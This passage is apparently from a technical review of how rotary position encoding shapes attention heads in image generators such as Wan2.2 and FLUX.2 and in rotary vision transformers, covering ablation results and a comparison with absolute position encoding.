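The frequencies explain why the fastest third is enough in Wan2.2. Along the width, it contains seven pairs, with frequencies from 1 down to about 0.07. The slowest pair takes 87 patches to complete a turn, and the grid is only 52 patches wide, so these pairs can distinguish all the columns. The pairs in the slowest third turn by at most 0.11 radians across the full width, so they barely distinguish one column from another. A head that attended evenly to all 14,040 patches would also score 0.002 (26/14,040), so without the faster pairs, these heads lose their preference for nearby patches.

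In FLUX.2, half of each head's channels do not rotate between image patches because the model reserves them for time and word order. Ge and colleagues concluded that these channels select patches by content, while the fast pairs set the shift. Adding the same number to every score would have no effect after the softmax, so the unrotated channels must contribute something that varies from key to key. They might only separate image patches from the text in the same sequence.

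They also report that the fast and unrotated channels together reproduce the full attention "almost exactly", with a cosine similarity of 0.994. That figure overstates the match, because the share of attention on surrounding patches fell from 0.926 to 0.776. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest weights and is barely affected by attention spread thinly over thousands of patches.

It is unclear how common such heads are. Ge and colleagues call a head local if its local share is above 0.5, but they don't say how many heads meet that threshold. The ablations cover eight of the 1,600 heads in each Wan2.2 network and eight of 2,688 in FLUX.2, and a fixed shift is described for only one head in each model. The other heads in the top eight attend locally but may spread their attention over several neighbours. The ablations also changed only the attention maps, not the generated pictures,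 so it is unclear how much either model relies on these heads.

Heads that attend at a long fixed offset may be rare. The same analysis of Qwen3-4B, a language model, found a head that attended most to the preceding token for 98.5% of queries. The best head reached 56% for the token two positions back and only 7% for the token ten back. Ge and colleagues do not report this search for image models. In FLUX.2 and Wan2.2, heads that attended mostly to distant patches relied on pairs that turned about 20 times more slowly than those of local heads, so the distant heads' scores hardly change with distance.

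Whole layers also differ in how much they rely on position. *FreeFlux* (2025) altered the rotation of the keys in different layers of FLUX.1-dev and compared the resulting images with the originals. Layer 2 depended most on position and layer 0 most on content, so reliance on position does not simply decline with depth.

Ge and colleagues regard a head that only copies a neighbour as a waste of attention. In their generator, Chimera, they removed position encoding and added short convolutions that combine neighbouring patches, so locality is built in rather than learned. A version without extra expert networks needed 1.7 times less computation than a comparable Wan 2.1 model to reach the same training loss. However, this version also replaced most of the attention layers with an operation that takes less computation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the convolutions.

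### Removing rotations from trained classifiers

Mannes and colleagues intervened on rotations in four trained rotary ViTs: a Base and a Small model from Heo and colleagues, another ViT-Base, and a Base-size DINOv3. Removing the rotation from a pair of dimensions removes that pair's positional effect exactly and requires no retraining. To measure the result, they shuffled the patch contents and trained linear classifiers to identify each patch's row and column from its vector.

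Removing the row rotations from Heo and colleagues' ViT-Base lowered its accuracy at identifying rows from 65.5% to 7.8%, close to the 7.1% expected from guessing. Column accuracy hardly changed, at 63.4% compared with 62.6%. Removing the column rotations instead lowered column accuracy and left row accuracy almost unchanged. The other models also separated the two axes, although removing the row rotations from DINOv3 lowered its column accuracy by 7 points. An offset head in such a model needs both sets of rotations. Without the row rotations, a head that attends to the right-hand neighbour would spread its attention over the entire next column.

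Rotations encode only the shift between patches, so the models must get absolute positions from somewhere else. Mannes and colleagues traced this information mainly to the image border. At the input to the fifth layer, the classifiers identified the row or column correctly for 95% to 100% of edge patches but only 14% to 56% of interior patches. When they prevented patches from attending to the class token and other extra tokens, accuracy at the edge was still 72% to 91%.

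Offset heads could produce this pattern. A head that attends to the left-hand neighbour has no target for patches in the first column, which may mark them as edge patches. Later layers could then pass this information inwards one step at a time, which would fit the steady fall in accuracy with distance from the edge. But broad heads could also detect the border, because a patch at the edge has neighbours on only one side. Mannes and colleagues did not test which heads were responsible.

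### Heads that restore rows or columns

A rotary model can also partly recover position information after losing it. Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in the first six layers and left the last six unchanged. By the last layer, the models had regained 50% to 71% of their normal spatial structure, measured by how closely the similarity of patch vectors followed distance on the grid.

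To find the heads responsible, they also kept the rotations of one head at a time switched off in the last six layers. Most of the important heads restored mainly one axis. In Heo and colleagues' ViT-Base, keeping head 6's rotations off reduced row recovery by 5.2 percentage points and column recovery by 0.1. In DINOv3, doing the same to head 2 reduced column recovery by 9.3 points and row recovery by 0.9. The exceptions included a DINOv3 head that restored both axes about equally.

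When the early rotations were missing, the head that restored the most spatial structure also mattered most for classification. Disabling it lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 to 7.6 points in the three models with a classifier, about a point more than disabling the next most important head. With the early rotations intact, disabling it lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, and in each model disabling some other head lowered it more.

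None of this shows that the heads attend at fixed shifts. Mannes and colleagues use "head" to mean one index across six layers, such as head 6 in each of layers 7 to 12. Those six heads share no weights and may do different things. Switching off rotations also disables every use of position, whether the head attends at one shift, along a whole row, or to similar patches nearby. A head that attends to the patch above might well restore rows rather than columns, but so might one that attends broadly to the rows above. The heads' attention distance and entropy did not establish what they compute. Averaging each head's attention by shift, separately in each layer, would show whether any of them are offset heads.

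### Absolute and rotary encoding compared

Models with absolute encoding did not recover in this way. When Mannes and colleagues removed the main position features before the third layer, spatial structure stayed weak through the rest of the network because no later layer adds position again. The classifiers depended on these features. Swapping them between patches of the same image lowered accuracy by 24 to 31 points more than swapping them with those of the patch at the same position in another image, which leaves the encoded position unchanged.

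An offset head in a late layer is therefore more vulnerable to losses in earlier layers under absolute encoding than under rotary encoding. This difference does not necessarily affect the accuracy of an intact model. DeiT III, which uses absolute encoding, scored 84.58% on 5,000 ImageNet images, and Heo and colleagues' rotary ViT-Base, trained with the same procedure, scored 84.64% on the same images.

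A ViT-Base trained with both position vectors and rotary encoding shows that the two are not interchangeable within a network. When its rotations were switched off, ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.5% to 37.4%, even though a linear classifier could identify a patch's exact position at the fifth layer's input slightly better than before (88.6% compared with 85.1%). The patch vectors still contained the positions, but this network had learned to attend using rotations and could not get the same effect from the position vectors alone.
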